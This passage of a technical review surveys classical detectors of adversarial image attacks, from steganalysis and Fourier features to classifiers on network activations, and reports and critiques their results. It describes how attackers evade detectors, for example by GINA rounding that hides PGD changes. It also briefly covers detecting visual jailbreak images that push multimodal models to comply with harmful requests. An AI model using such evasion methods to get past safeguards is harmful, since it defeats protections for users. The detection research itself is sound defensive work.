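Each linear discriminant gives more weight to features whose averages differ greatly between the classes relative to their ordinary variation. It trains on a random subset of the features and a random resample of the images, and the ensemble combines the discriminants' decisions. The ensemble resembles a random forest with a linear rule in place of each tree. Liu and colleagues used the default settings, under which the software tunes the number of discriminants and the size of the feature subsets by measuring errors on images left out of each resample.

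They attacked 40,000 images using VGG-16 as the target network, trained a separate detector for each attack, and tested on 10,000 images. In the table, ε is in brightness levels, and each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% |
| Iterative FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% |
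| Iterative FGSM, ε = 8 | 96.0% / 3.9% | 98.1% / 2.0% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% |

The larger feature set helps most against the attacks that make the smallest changes. Liu and colleagues also weighted each pixel by its estimated chance of being altered, which raised SRM's detection rate for Carlini-Wagner to 93.4%. Estimating those chances requires access to the target network, so this version can't work from the image alone.

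The paper attributes the method's weaker performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to the small size of the images. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 horizontal pairs of neighbouring pixels in each colour channel, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 992, so statistics estimated from it are noisier.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, could not reproduce these rates. They trained SRM detectors on FGSM attacks against a newer network, EfficientNet-b0, and fixed the false alarm rate at 5%. The standard version, which uses only brightness, detected 72% of FGSM images, 65% of PGD images and 69% of Carlini-Wagner images. A colour version detected 83%, 81% and 84%, in the same order.

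Bonnet and colleagues suggest that either finer attacks or rounding could explain the gap. Attack software often produces fractional pixel values, such as 113.4, whereas an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. A detector could use the fractions to spot an attack, and rounding them can also undo a very small attack. But Liu and colleagues' FGSM and iterative FGSM attacks changed pixel values by whole numbers, so fractions can't explain the high rates for those two attacks.

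Smaller perturbations better explain the FGSM results. Bonnet and colleagues increased the perturbation only until each image fooled the network. Their average L2 distance for FGSM was 286 over 150,528 pixel values, equivalent to about 0.7 levels per value. Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM attack used a perturbation of 2 levels.

Bonnet and colleagues then used steganography to hide the attack. After running PGD, they chose how to round each pixel value so that the image still fooled the network but the change was hard to detect. Their most effective method, GINA, favours changes in the same direction as those already made nearby. It cut the colour detector's detection rate from 81.2% to 5.4%, about the same as the detector's false alarm rate. The average L2 distance rose from 84 to 168, but they report that the changes remained invisible. They didn't retrain the detector on the disguised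 images, which might have restored some of its detection rate.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues wrote that an attacker could not directly apply the usual attacks on detectors to theirs, because it isn't a neural network. In the published version (2019), they say only that this is hard. GINA reduced the irregularities that the features measure, so it didn't need to attack the ensemble directly.

### Frequency features with untuned classifiers

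A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. Rapid changes between neighbouring pixels appear as high-frequency waves.

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, used the magnitudes from CIFAR-10 images as features. Their main detector was scikit-learn's logistic regression without any tuning. They also compared other classifiers on FGSM attacks with ε = 0.03, which covers five of the six methods considered here:

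| Classifier | Accuracy on FGSM |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.1% |
| Random forest | 97.8% |
| SVM | 96.1% |
| Decision tree | 95.2% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 72.5% |

This comparison comes closest to testing the classical methods with default settings on adversarial images. It also shows how much the choice of features matters. Logistic regression should be near chance on the raw pixels of such images, yet it does best on their Fourier magnitudes. A magnitude doesn't depend on whether a wave starts with a peak or a trough, so perturbations with opposite signs no longer cancel. K-nearest neighbours probably does worst because low-frequency waves, which describe the picture's content, have the largest magnitudes and dominate the distances.

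The phase was almost useless, with scores between 50.5% and 52.8% for all five attacks. The magnitudes worked only for some attacks. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.997 for FGSM and 0.98 for BIM and PGD, but 0.61 for DeepFool and 0.56 for Carlini-Wagner. If the Carlini-Wagner changes were as small as those that Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10, they had about a hundredth of the energy of a 0.03 change to every value.

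Harder and colleagues concluded that attacks mainly affect middle frequencies. For BIM, the two middle quarters of the coefficients gave AUCs of 0.98 and 0.985, while the first and last quarters gave 0.54 and 0.59. However, in the standard ordering of their formula, the low frequencies are at both ends and the highest are in the middle. If they used that ordering, their results show that attacks mainly affect high frequencies, as expected from the neighbour-difference argument. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) uses the same features, with logistic regression or a random forest, to study the perturbations in a widely used robustness benchmark.

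Other detectors measure how far an image departs from the usual statistics of photographs. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) adjusts each pixel for the brightness and contrast around it, then fits a bell-shaped curve to the adjusted values and uses the curve's shape and width as features.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, trained an SVM on how strongly an image matches a set of patterns called Krawtchouk functions, which respond to both the frequency and the location of a change. On ImageNet, accuracy against PGD ranged from 81.2% when the attack targeted VGG-16 to 97.3% when it targeted Swin-B, a more recent network. The detector never uses the target network, but the network affects accuracy because it determines the perturbation. For BIM attacks on VGG-16, the detector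 caught 87.4% of adversarial images, and the reported precision implies a false alarm rate of 24%.

### FeatureLens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 features and report much higher accuracy than Wang and colleagues.

| Feature group | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | Shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies; concentration and average strength of high frequencies; entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast of the spectrum |
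| Brightness gradient | 39 | Mean, standard deviation and entropy, plus a 36-part histogram of directions |
| Edges and texture | 2 | Density of edges and average response to striped patterns |
| Distance from clean images | 1 | A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) score |

The gradient here is how quickly brightness changes across the picture, and it is unrelated to the network gradient that attacks use. Entropy measures how evenly values are spread. Yang and colleagues rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

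The MMD score measures how far an image's features lie from those of a clean reference set. For a single image and an RBF kernel, this means measuring its average similarity to the reference images. The batch test of Grosse and colleagues uses the same statistic, but Carlini and Wagner found that it couldn't distinguish their adversarial images from clean ones, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. That test compared the images themselves, so its failure doesn't rule out a useful score based on better features.

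Yang and colleagues trained an SVM with an RBF kernel, a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and XGBoost, a library for boosted trees. They set XGBoost to use 100 trees, a maximum depth of 6 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first two values are the library's usual defaults, but the default learning rate is 0.3. The neural network is not one of the six classical methods.

The tests used FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Other" is the average accuracy on the three attacks not used in training and on a mixed test set of all four.

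| Trained on | SVM: same | SVM: other | Neural network: same | Neural network: other | XGBoost: same | XGBoost: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.80 | 97.58 | 99.60 | 93.15 | 99.75 | 92.43 |
| PGD | 98.10 | 97.29 | 99.40 | 95.18 | 99.85 | 94.72 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.40 | 94.95 | 99.50 | 94.60 | 99.70 | 95.49 |
| DAmageNet | 98.16 | 97.91 | 99.62 | 93.77 | 99.50 | 98.08 |

When the training and test attacks are the same, XGBoost has the highest accuracy in three of the four cases. When they differ, the SVM has a higher average accuracy than XGBoost, at 96.9% against 95.2%, but XGBoost has the higher average AUC. Yang and colleagues call XGBoost the best in this setting too.

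In the reported comparisons where training used PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples, all three classifiers transfer worst when trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. Accuracy falls to 88.8% for the SVM, 86.2% for the neural network and 89.8% for XGBoost. XGBoost's AUC is still 0.99, so it nearly always ranks adversarial images above clean ones, and most of its errors come from a decision threshold that doesn't fit DAmageNet.

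The paper gives two conflicting data splits, one of 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and one into three equal parts. The same-attack accuracies for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are all multiples of 0.05%, which is consistent with a test set of 2,000 images, the size an equal split would give. The paper also reserves DAmageNet for testing but reports results for classifiers trained on it.

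Yang and colleagues also tested visual jailbreak images, which attackers alter to make a model that accepts both images and text comply with harmful requests.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.82% | 0.930 |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 0.958 |
| 64/255 | 94.83% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.20% | 0.987 |

Larger changes are easier to detect, as expected, but 16/255 is already twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and four times the usual ImageNet one. Each test set should contain 200 images, which would make every accuracy a multiple of 0.5%. The reported figures don't all fit this, so they must be averages over several runs or come from a different split.

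### The separability theorem

Yang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why simple classifiers can separate the images. Write φ(x) for the 51 features of a clean image and φ(x') for those of its attacked copy. Their first theorem states that

‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂²,

where δ₁ is the change in high-frequency energy and δ₂ is the change in gradient entropy. This is true of any feature vector that contains those two quantities, because a sum of squares is at least as large as two of its terms. It gives no minimum size for either change, and both could be zero.

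The second theorem states that if the features move by more than the variation within a class, a linear classifier can separate x from x'. The proof sets

w = φ(x') − φ(x) and b = −w·φ(x) − ½‖w‖².

The clean image then scores −½‖w‖² and the attacked copy scores +½‖w‖². The calculation is correct, but it works for any two distinct points and doesn't use the condition about variation within a class. It also gives a different boundary for each pair, while a detector needs one boundary for all images. A detector can't compute w for a new image because it doesn't have the clean original.

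Even when attacks change a feature by a large amount, a single threshold on that feature may not separate clean images from attacked ones. Suppose the feature has values 0 and 1 in two clean images, and attacks change these to 2 and −1, respectively. Each attack moves the value by 2, twice the distance between the clean images, and a threshold can separate each clean image from its attacked version. No single threshold can separate both clean images from both attacked ones, because the attacked values lie on either side of the clean values.

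A shared linear boundary would be plausible if attacks moved the features of most images in a similar direction. The high accuracies are consistent with that, but they don't test it because none of the three classifiers is linear.

### Could the detector be recognising file processing?

XGBoost's 99.7% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner attacks with 51 features is surprisingly high. SRM, with 34,671 features, detected 90.9% of such attacks and gave false alarms on 11.9% of clean images. The same 51 features gave only 86.8% accuracy on jailbreak images with changes of up to 16 levels. Differences in attack settings or the amount of training data could explain XGBoost's high accuracy, but so could a difference in how the researchers prepared the clean and attacked images.

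ImageNet pictures are usually JPEG files of various sizes. To attack one, researchers typically crop or resize it to fit the network, and they may save the result in another format. Resizing changes the balance of frequencies, and JPEG compression leaves patterns in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. If the clean images didn't go through the same steps, a classifier could separate them from the attacked images by detecting the processing instead of the attack.

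In the main text, Yang and colleagues give no image size, file format or resizing procedure for the clean or attacked images, so it is unclear whether both were processed the same way. DAmageNet is a particular concern because its attacked images come ready-made. The good transfer between attacks doesn't rule out a processing difference, since a difference shared across attacks would also transfer. Sending clean images through the whole attack procedure with the perturbation set to zero would test this directly. If the detector flagged them, it would be responding to the processing.

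The importance of individual features is only weak evidence of whether XGBoost detected attacks or resizing. The classifier relied heavily on the share of energy at middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum and one of the 36 direction bins. Either an attack or resizing could affect the frequency features. It is less clear why a perturbation would favour one narrow range of directions.

Yang and colleagues report no test against an informed attacker, since all their attacks targeted an image model without trying to keep the 51 features normal. Wang and colleagues argue that detectors with a few fixed features are especially easy to evade, because an attacker can add a penalty for changing those features. Their detector uses a secret key to choose which image patterns to measure, but they acknowledge that an attacker could still work around it with enough queries. FeatureLens has no secret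 key, and GINA showed that an attacker can make neighbouring changes agree without access to a detector's weights.

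## Classifiers trained on the attacked network's scores and activations

A detector can also examine how the target network responds to an image. Without changing the network, the defender runs clean images and attacked copies through it, records its outputs or intermediate activations, and trains a classical classifier to tell the two sets of records apart. At test time, the network processes each new image and the classifier labels the resulting record as clean or attacked.

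These detectors require access to the attacked network, so they address only the weaker form of the question. Some need only the class scores, one number per category, which some online services return along with the label. Others need a copy of the network because they use its activations, the values that units in the inner layers compute.

Because an attack aligns with the network's weights, its effect usually grows from layer to layer until the label changes. This makes the attack more visible in the activations than in the pixels. But if an attacked picture of a ship gets the label "frog", its last-layer activations have moved towards those of real frogs, and the detector has to recognise that they still aren't typical of frogs. In all the results below, the attackers were unaware of the detector.

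### An SVM on class scores

Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, trained an SVM with an RBF kernel using only a CIFAR-10 network's ten class scores. They attacked every training image, recorded the scores for each original and its attacked copy, and trained the SVM to return 1 for clean images and −1 for adversarial ones. They chose C and γ by a coarse grid search followed by a finer one but don't report the chosen values, so the results don't show how well the default settings would work.

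They compared the SVM with an earlier method proposed by Kwon and colleagues, which uses only the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. They set the threshold on that gap by training a decision tree with a single split. Each cell in the table gives the threshold's accuracy, then the SVM's. Half the images were clean, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Attack | VGG19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet18 |
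|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.60% / 82.08% | 72.60% / 76.05% | 70.40% / 72.58% |
| BIM | 85.20% / 98.70% | 81.50% / 83.60% | 85.48% / 89.48% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.90% / 90.05% | 93.65% / 93.80% | 93.53% / 93.58% |
| Boundary attack | 97.53% / 96.30% | 96.50% / 95.50% | 97.20% / 96.28% |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for pixel statistics, where FGSM was easy to detect and Carlini-Wagner was hard. Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack make the smallest change they can, so their adversarial examples lie just past the border between two categories, where the top two scores are almost equal. A threshold on the gap between those scores detects these examples directly. Compared with the threshold, the SVM is barely better on Carlini-Wagner and about a point worse on the boundary attack.

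The FGSM figures are hard to interpret. Uelwer and colleagues set the step size so that the attack would succeed about half the time, and the networks classified 40% of the attacked images correctly. The table includes these failed attacks as adversarial examples. The perturbation size also varied between networks, with an average L2 distance of 17.6 on VGG19, 2.7 on ResNet18 and 0.26 on GoogLeNet.

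The SVM has a clearer advantage when the attacks are mixed. In one test on VGG19, half the images were clean, a quarter came from Carlini-Wagner and a quarter from BIM. The SVM's accuracy was 89.9% and the threshold's was 67.4%. Carlini-Wagner leaves the top two scores close together, whereas 100 steps of BIM probably push them further apart than in clean images, so a single threshold can't detect both. If the threshold kept its 89.9% accuracy on the clean and Carlini-Wagner images but missed every BIM image, it would score 0.75 × 89.9%, or 67.4%, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation comes within 1.3 points of the reported figure for each of the other five mixtures that include BIM.

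### Logistic regression on density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reduced each image to two numbers and gave them to a logistic regression. One is a density, which measures how many familiar examples surround the image:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

Here φ(x) is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer, and the sum runs over the training images in the category that the network predicts for x. The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. An image of a real frog should have more training images of frogs nearby than an image of a ship misclassified as a frog.

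The other number is an uncertainty. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units in the network at each training step. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on after training and ran each image through the network T = 50 times, so the predictions varied. If ŷₜ is the list of category probabilities from run t, and ȳ is the average over all runs, then

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ·ŷₜ − ȳ·ȳ.

U is 0 when every run gives the same probabilities, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when half the runs are certain of "ship" and the other half are certain of "frog".

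The clean class included images with random noise about as large as the attack's changes, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging any disturbance at all. The attacks included JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and two versions of BIM. One version stopped at the first wrong label and the other continued well past it. The AUCs were as follows, with SVHN being a set of photographed house numbers:

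| Data | FGSM | BIM, stopped early | BIM, continued | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

The two versions of BIM show why the detector needs both uncertainty and density. On CIFAR-10, the version that stopped early raised uncertainty for 83% of images, but the version that continued raised it for only 4%, because by then the network consistently gave the wrong label. The first version lowered density for 76% of images and the second for 99%.

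The Carlini-Wagner column covers a variant of the attack that limits the number of altered pixels. On CIFAR-10, the altered images were an average L2 distance of 2.70 from the originals, about sixteen times what Carlini and Wagner reported for their L2 attack. The AUC of 0.922 is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks that make the smallest changes.

### Distances inside the network

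Density depends on how many neighbours an image has within a certain distance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that the number of neighbours can be the same for a clean and an attacked image, and measured how quickly that number grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the points inside it by 4. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies them by 8. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) inverts this relation to estimate the dimension from the growth. If rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour,

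LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. It rises to about 8.5 if the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, because most of the neighbours then lie near the outer edge, as they do in a space with many dimensions.

Ordinary images vary in relatively few ways, but an attack can change every pixel independently, which moves the image in directions where ordinary images don't vary. Its neighbours may then come from several categories. Ma and colleagues estimated, at each layer, the number of directions in which the data vary around an image, and trained a classifier on these estimates. The estimates were higher for attacked images, particularly in the deeper layers, and could be used to separate them from clean ones with 20 neighbours drawn from random batches of only 100 images.

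Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the adversarial examples came from a different network. This is a serious gap because Fenaux and colleagues consider such transfer attacks the most realistic.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the activations of each category as a bell-shaped cloud. Each cloud has its own centre μ_c, and all of them share one covariance matrix S. The score for an image is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the closest centre:

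M(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the list of activations in one layer. The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the category ordinarily varies little. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of one unit adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. An attack that leaves the usual range of variation even slightly can therefore stand out.

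Before computing the final score, Lee and colleagues shift the image slightly in the direction that raises M, which they found separates normal and abnormal images better. They repeat the calculation for several layers and use logistic regression to weight the layers' scores.

A one-class SVM goes about the same task by learning a border around clean examples alone. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, trained one for each recorded layer. The score for an image with activations h is

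O(x) = Σ αₛ exp(−γ‖h − s‖²) − ρ,

where the sum runs over the support vectors s, αₛ is the weight of each, and ρ is a constant. A low score means that the image resembles few of the clean examples. The name suggests that the detector needs no attacked images, but Craighero and colleagues used them to tune the SVM's settings and to fit the logistic regression that combines the layers.

They also built ENAD, a detector that combines the LID, Mahalanobis and one-class SVM scores using logistic regression. They tested all four detectors on two networks (DenseNet and ResNet) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100). The AUCs below are averages over the six network-dataset combinations.

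| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.919 |
| One-class SVM | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.883 | 0.930 |
| ENAD | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.906 | 0.947 |

The Mahalanobis detector and the one-class SVM perform almost identically, probably because they work from much the same measurements. Before training the SVM, Craighero and colleagues subtracted the category's centre from the activations and then whitened them, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. The ordinary squared distance from the centre after whitening equals the squared Mahalanobis distance before it.

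Lee and colleagues probably mislabelled AUCs as detection rates in one of their main results. They report that their detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 82.9% for LID. Those percentages nearly match Craighero and colleagues' AUCs for the same comparison, 0.959 and 0.823. A LID detector that caught 82.9% of attacks at that false alarm rate would normally have an AUC of at least 0.89.

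ENAD's lead depends on training with the attack it has to detect. When the training and test attacks were the same, it had the highest AUC, or tied for it, in 22 of 24 cases. When Craighero and colleagues tuned and trained all the detectors on FGSM and tested them on the other three attacks, ENAD led in only 7 of 18 cases and the one-class SVM in 9. The worst failure was on BIM attacks against a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where LID's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.31. An AUC of 0.31 means LID usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. In the same test, the Mahalanobis detector stayed at 0.98, but ENAD fell to 0.60, probably because its logistic regression relied on the LID scores.

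### Filter statistics and a chain of SVMs

Li and Li, in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, kept several numbers for every filter, whereas the distance-based detectors reduce each layer to a single number. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter outputs a grid of values. Li and Li recorded the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each grid. They also applied PCA to the filter outputs, divided each component by its normal spread, and recorded the average absolute value of the result.

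One detector arranges SVMs in a cascade, one per layer. The first SVM clears the images that are obviously clean and passes the rest to the next, which also receives the earlier features. The cascade flags an image only if every stage passes it on, so the detection rates of the stages multiply. If nine stages each pass on 98% of the attacked images they receive, the cascade catches 0.98⁹, or about 83%, of them. False alarm rates also multiply, and the cascade is designed to lower them this way. On VGG-16, the first SVM alone could clear more than 80% of normal images without error.

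Li and Li used ImageNet pictures and the L-BFGS attack, an early method that uses a general-purpose optimiser to find a small change that leads to a chosen wrong category. They set the SVM's C to 0.005, far below the default of 1. Detectors that used a single layer were 57.5% to 79.0% accurate on AlexNet and 71.2% to 84.1% accurate on VGG-16. The cascade reached 83.4% on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16. The test set contained 5,000 normal and 2,000 attacked images, so a detector that called everything normal would have been 71% accurate. The AlexNet cascade's AUC of 0.907 is easier to compare with other results.

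An earlier version of Li and Li's detector reached 99% accuracy. It used the last principal components of a fully connected layer, where some attacked images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. They abandoned it because those components hardly affect the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could easily remove these extreme values.

### Nearest neighbours among training images

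K-nearest neighbours failed on raw pixels because it matched pictures by content and ignored the attack. Inside the network, matching by content becomes useful, because the detector can compare the neighbours' true categories with the network's answer. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, found the 1,000 ImageNet training images whose activations were closest to those of the new image x. They then scored the category c that the network had predicted:

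s(x, c) = Σ wᵢ·1[cᵢ = c] / Σ wᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the true category of the i-th neighbour, and 1[cᵢ = c] is 1 if that category matches the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights wᵢ, the score is the share of neighbours that match. The detector rejects the image if the score is below a threshold, and it needs adversarial examples only to choose that threshold. An attacked picture of a revolver that the network labelled "mousetrap" scored 0.00. A picture of a jeep labelled "pickup truck" scored 0.11 and passed, since jeeps and pickup trucks have similar activations even without an attack.

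The results on the target network, OverFeat, depended heavily on the layer and on how Carrara and colleagues prepared the activations. The table gives accuracy on FGSM and L-BFGS attacks combined with equal weights, with the threshold set so that the two types of error are equally common.

| Layer | No preparation | Scaled to equal length | PCA and whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pooling layer | 70.3% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
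| First fully connected layer | 82.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Second fully connected layer | 82.1% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

Whitening added nearly 15 points in the pooling layer but subtracted 7 and 9 points in the fully connected layers. Carrara and colleagues suggest that dropout, used in training those layers of OverFeat, had already made their units less redundant.

A test on a newer network, InceptionV3, compared twelve successive layers against an iterative attack. Detection accuracy rose from 60.9% in the earliest layer to 85.0% in the eighth, then fell to 52.8% in the last, little better than chance. Early layers represent edges and textures, which are weak evidence of the category. By the last layer, the attack has moved the activations so close to those of the category the network wrongly predicts that their neighbours belong to it too.

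### Nearest neighbours by the cost of a second attack

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, ran several standard attacks on each incoming image and used the number of iterations, a measure of how hard the image was to attack, as features. Training tends to place clean images well inside their category, whereas most attacks stop soon after crossing into another category, so changing an adversarial image's label back takes fewer steps than changing a clean image's label. With BIM as the second attack, adversarial MNIST images took about 16 queries to the network on average, and clean ones took 148. The averages were 14 and 65 on CIFAR-10, and 1 and 4 on ImageNet.

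The nearest-neighbour detector compares these counts with those of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and classifies the input by a vote among the closest 100. With four second attacks used together, its accuracy averaged 99.4% on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet.

The method works well only when the target network separates its categories well. On a CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% test accuracy, the BIM count gave an AUC of only 0.71 for FGSM attacks, because many clean images also lay near a decision boundary. On another CIFAR-10 network with 90.5% accuracy, the AUC was 0.90.

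A detector built only on the boundary attack, one of the four second attacks, could protect a network that returns only a label, unlike the other designs in this group. It averaged 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on ImageNet. It needed many queries, about 744 for each clean CIFAR-10 image.

### Disagreement between two networks

In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018), Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues gave an SVM the ten category probabilities from each of two separately trained networks. For CIFAR-10, the networks were VGG16 and ResNet50. They used scikit-learn's SVM with an RBF kernel and mention no tuning, so they may have kept the other settings at their defaults.

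To build the training data, Monteiro and colleagues attacked about half the images. For each one, they chose one of the two networks at random as the target and increased the size of the change until that network made a mistake. The table gives the SVM's accuracy, for MNIST and then CIFAR-10, when it is trained on the attack in the row and tested on the attack in the column. Where the two attacks are the same, the accuracy comes from cross-validation. The last three rows are ordinary kinds of damage, which they also increased until a network failed.

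| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| JSMA | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.67 |
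| Gaussian noise | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.72 |

On CIFAR-10, training the SVM on one of the four deliberate attacks and testing it on another lowers its performance by at most four points. It transfers much better than LID did, partly because of how the test was designed. Each attack targeted one network and stopped as soon as that network failed, so the other network usually still gave the right answer. All four attacks therefore produced the same sign, a disagreement between the two networks. Blur and noise had to alter the image much more to cause an error, which probably disturbed both networks and gave the SVM a different pattern to learn.

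The test has two weaknesses. It includes no attack designed to fool both networks at once, and such an attack would remove the disagreement between them. It also uses images from the networks' training set, which networks usually classify almost perfectly. On new CIFAR-10 images, each network is wrong about 8% of the time, and not always on the same images. The SVM could mistake these natural disagreements for attacks, so its false alarm rate in use may be higher than the rate in the table.

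### How much the choice of classifier matters

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they trained four classical methods on the same features, the costs of the four second attacks on MNIST images. They used scikit-learn's default settings for the SVM, decision tree and random forest. The last row shows a simple rule that uses no attacked images. It measures how far each cost falls below the average for clean images and flags an image if at least three of the four costs are unusually low.

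| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 96.85% | 2.1% |
| K-nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 93.73% | 1.2% |
| SVM | 96.43% | 2.5% |
| Decision tree | 90.78% | 0.6% |
| Random forest | 90.68% | 0.6% |
| Thresholds only | 96.35% | 2.1% |

At the same false alarm rate, k-nearest neighbours beats the plain thresholds by half a percentage point. The tree and the forest seem to do worse, but they also raise fewer false alarms. Reducing k from 100 to 5, scikit-learn's default, also makes k-nearest neighbours seem worse and raise fewer false alarms, so much of the difference may come from where each method sets its threshold. K-nearest neighbours does well here with four informative features, although it was by far the weakest method on the Fourier magnitudes that Harder and colleagues used.

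Changing the features has a much larger effect than changing the classifier. LID and the Mahalanobis detector both pass their scores to a logistic regression, but their AUCs for Carlini-Wagner attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet differ by 0.136. For the same attack on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, whitening the activations raised the one-class SVM's AUC from 0.826 to 0.902. In Carrara and colleagues' tests on OverFeat, the choice of layer and preparation changed accuracy by up to 15 points, while three ways of weighting the neighbours' votes differed by at most 2.4 points.

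A weak feature also limits any classifier. Gao's detectors used a single feature, the change in confidence scores after filtering, so they could only split its range of values into intervals labelled "clean" or "adversarial". When Gao combined FGSM and BIM attacks in one set, the best tuned classifier detected 66% of the FGSM images and 68% of the BIM images.

The choice of classifier matters more when different attacks push a feature in opposite directions, as Carlini-Wagner and BIM apparently do with the gap between the top two scores. Logistic regression on that gap would fail for the same reason as the single threshold. An SVM with a curved boundary or a decision tree with two splits can flag both ends of the range. Uelwer and colleagues' SVM also used all ten scores, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the more flexible classifier and how much from the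 extra features.

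## Using a classical model to check the network's answer

Most of the detectors described so far learn to label inputs as clean or adversarial. A classical model can instead learn the network's task and check the network's answers. Suppose a network and a random forest both learn to sort photographs into ten categories. If the network labels a picture "frog" and the forest labels it "ship", the system flags the picture as adversarial. If they agree, the system accepts the label.

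This design needs no adversarial examples for training, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the defender has seen. It does need a classical model accurate enough to agree with the network on clean inputs, and it fails if an attack pushes both models to the same wrong label. Monteiro and colleagues' detector also relied on disagreement, but between two networks of similar accuracy. A classical model is usually far less accurate than a network on photographs, so the two will often disagree on unaltered images.

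### A random forest as the second opinion

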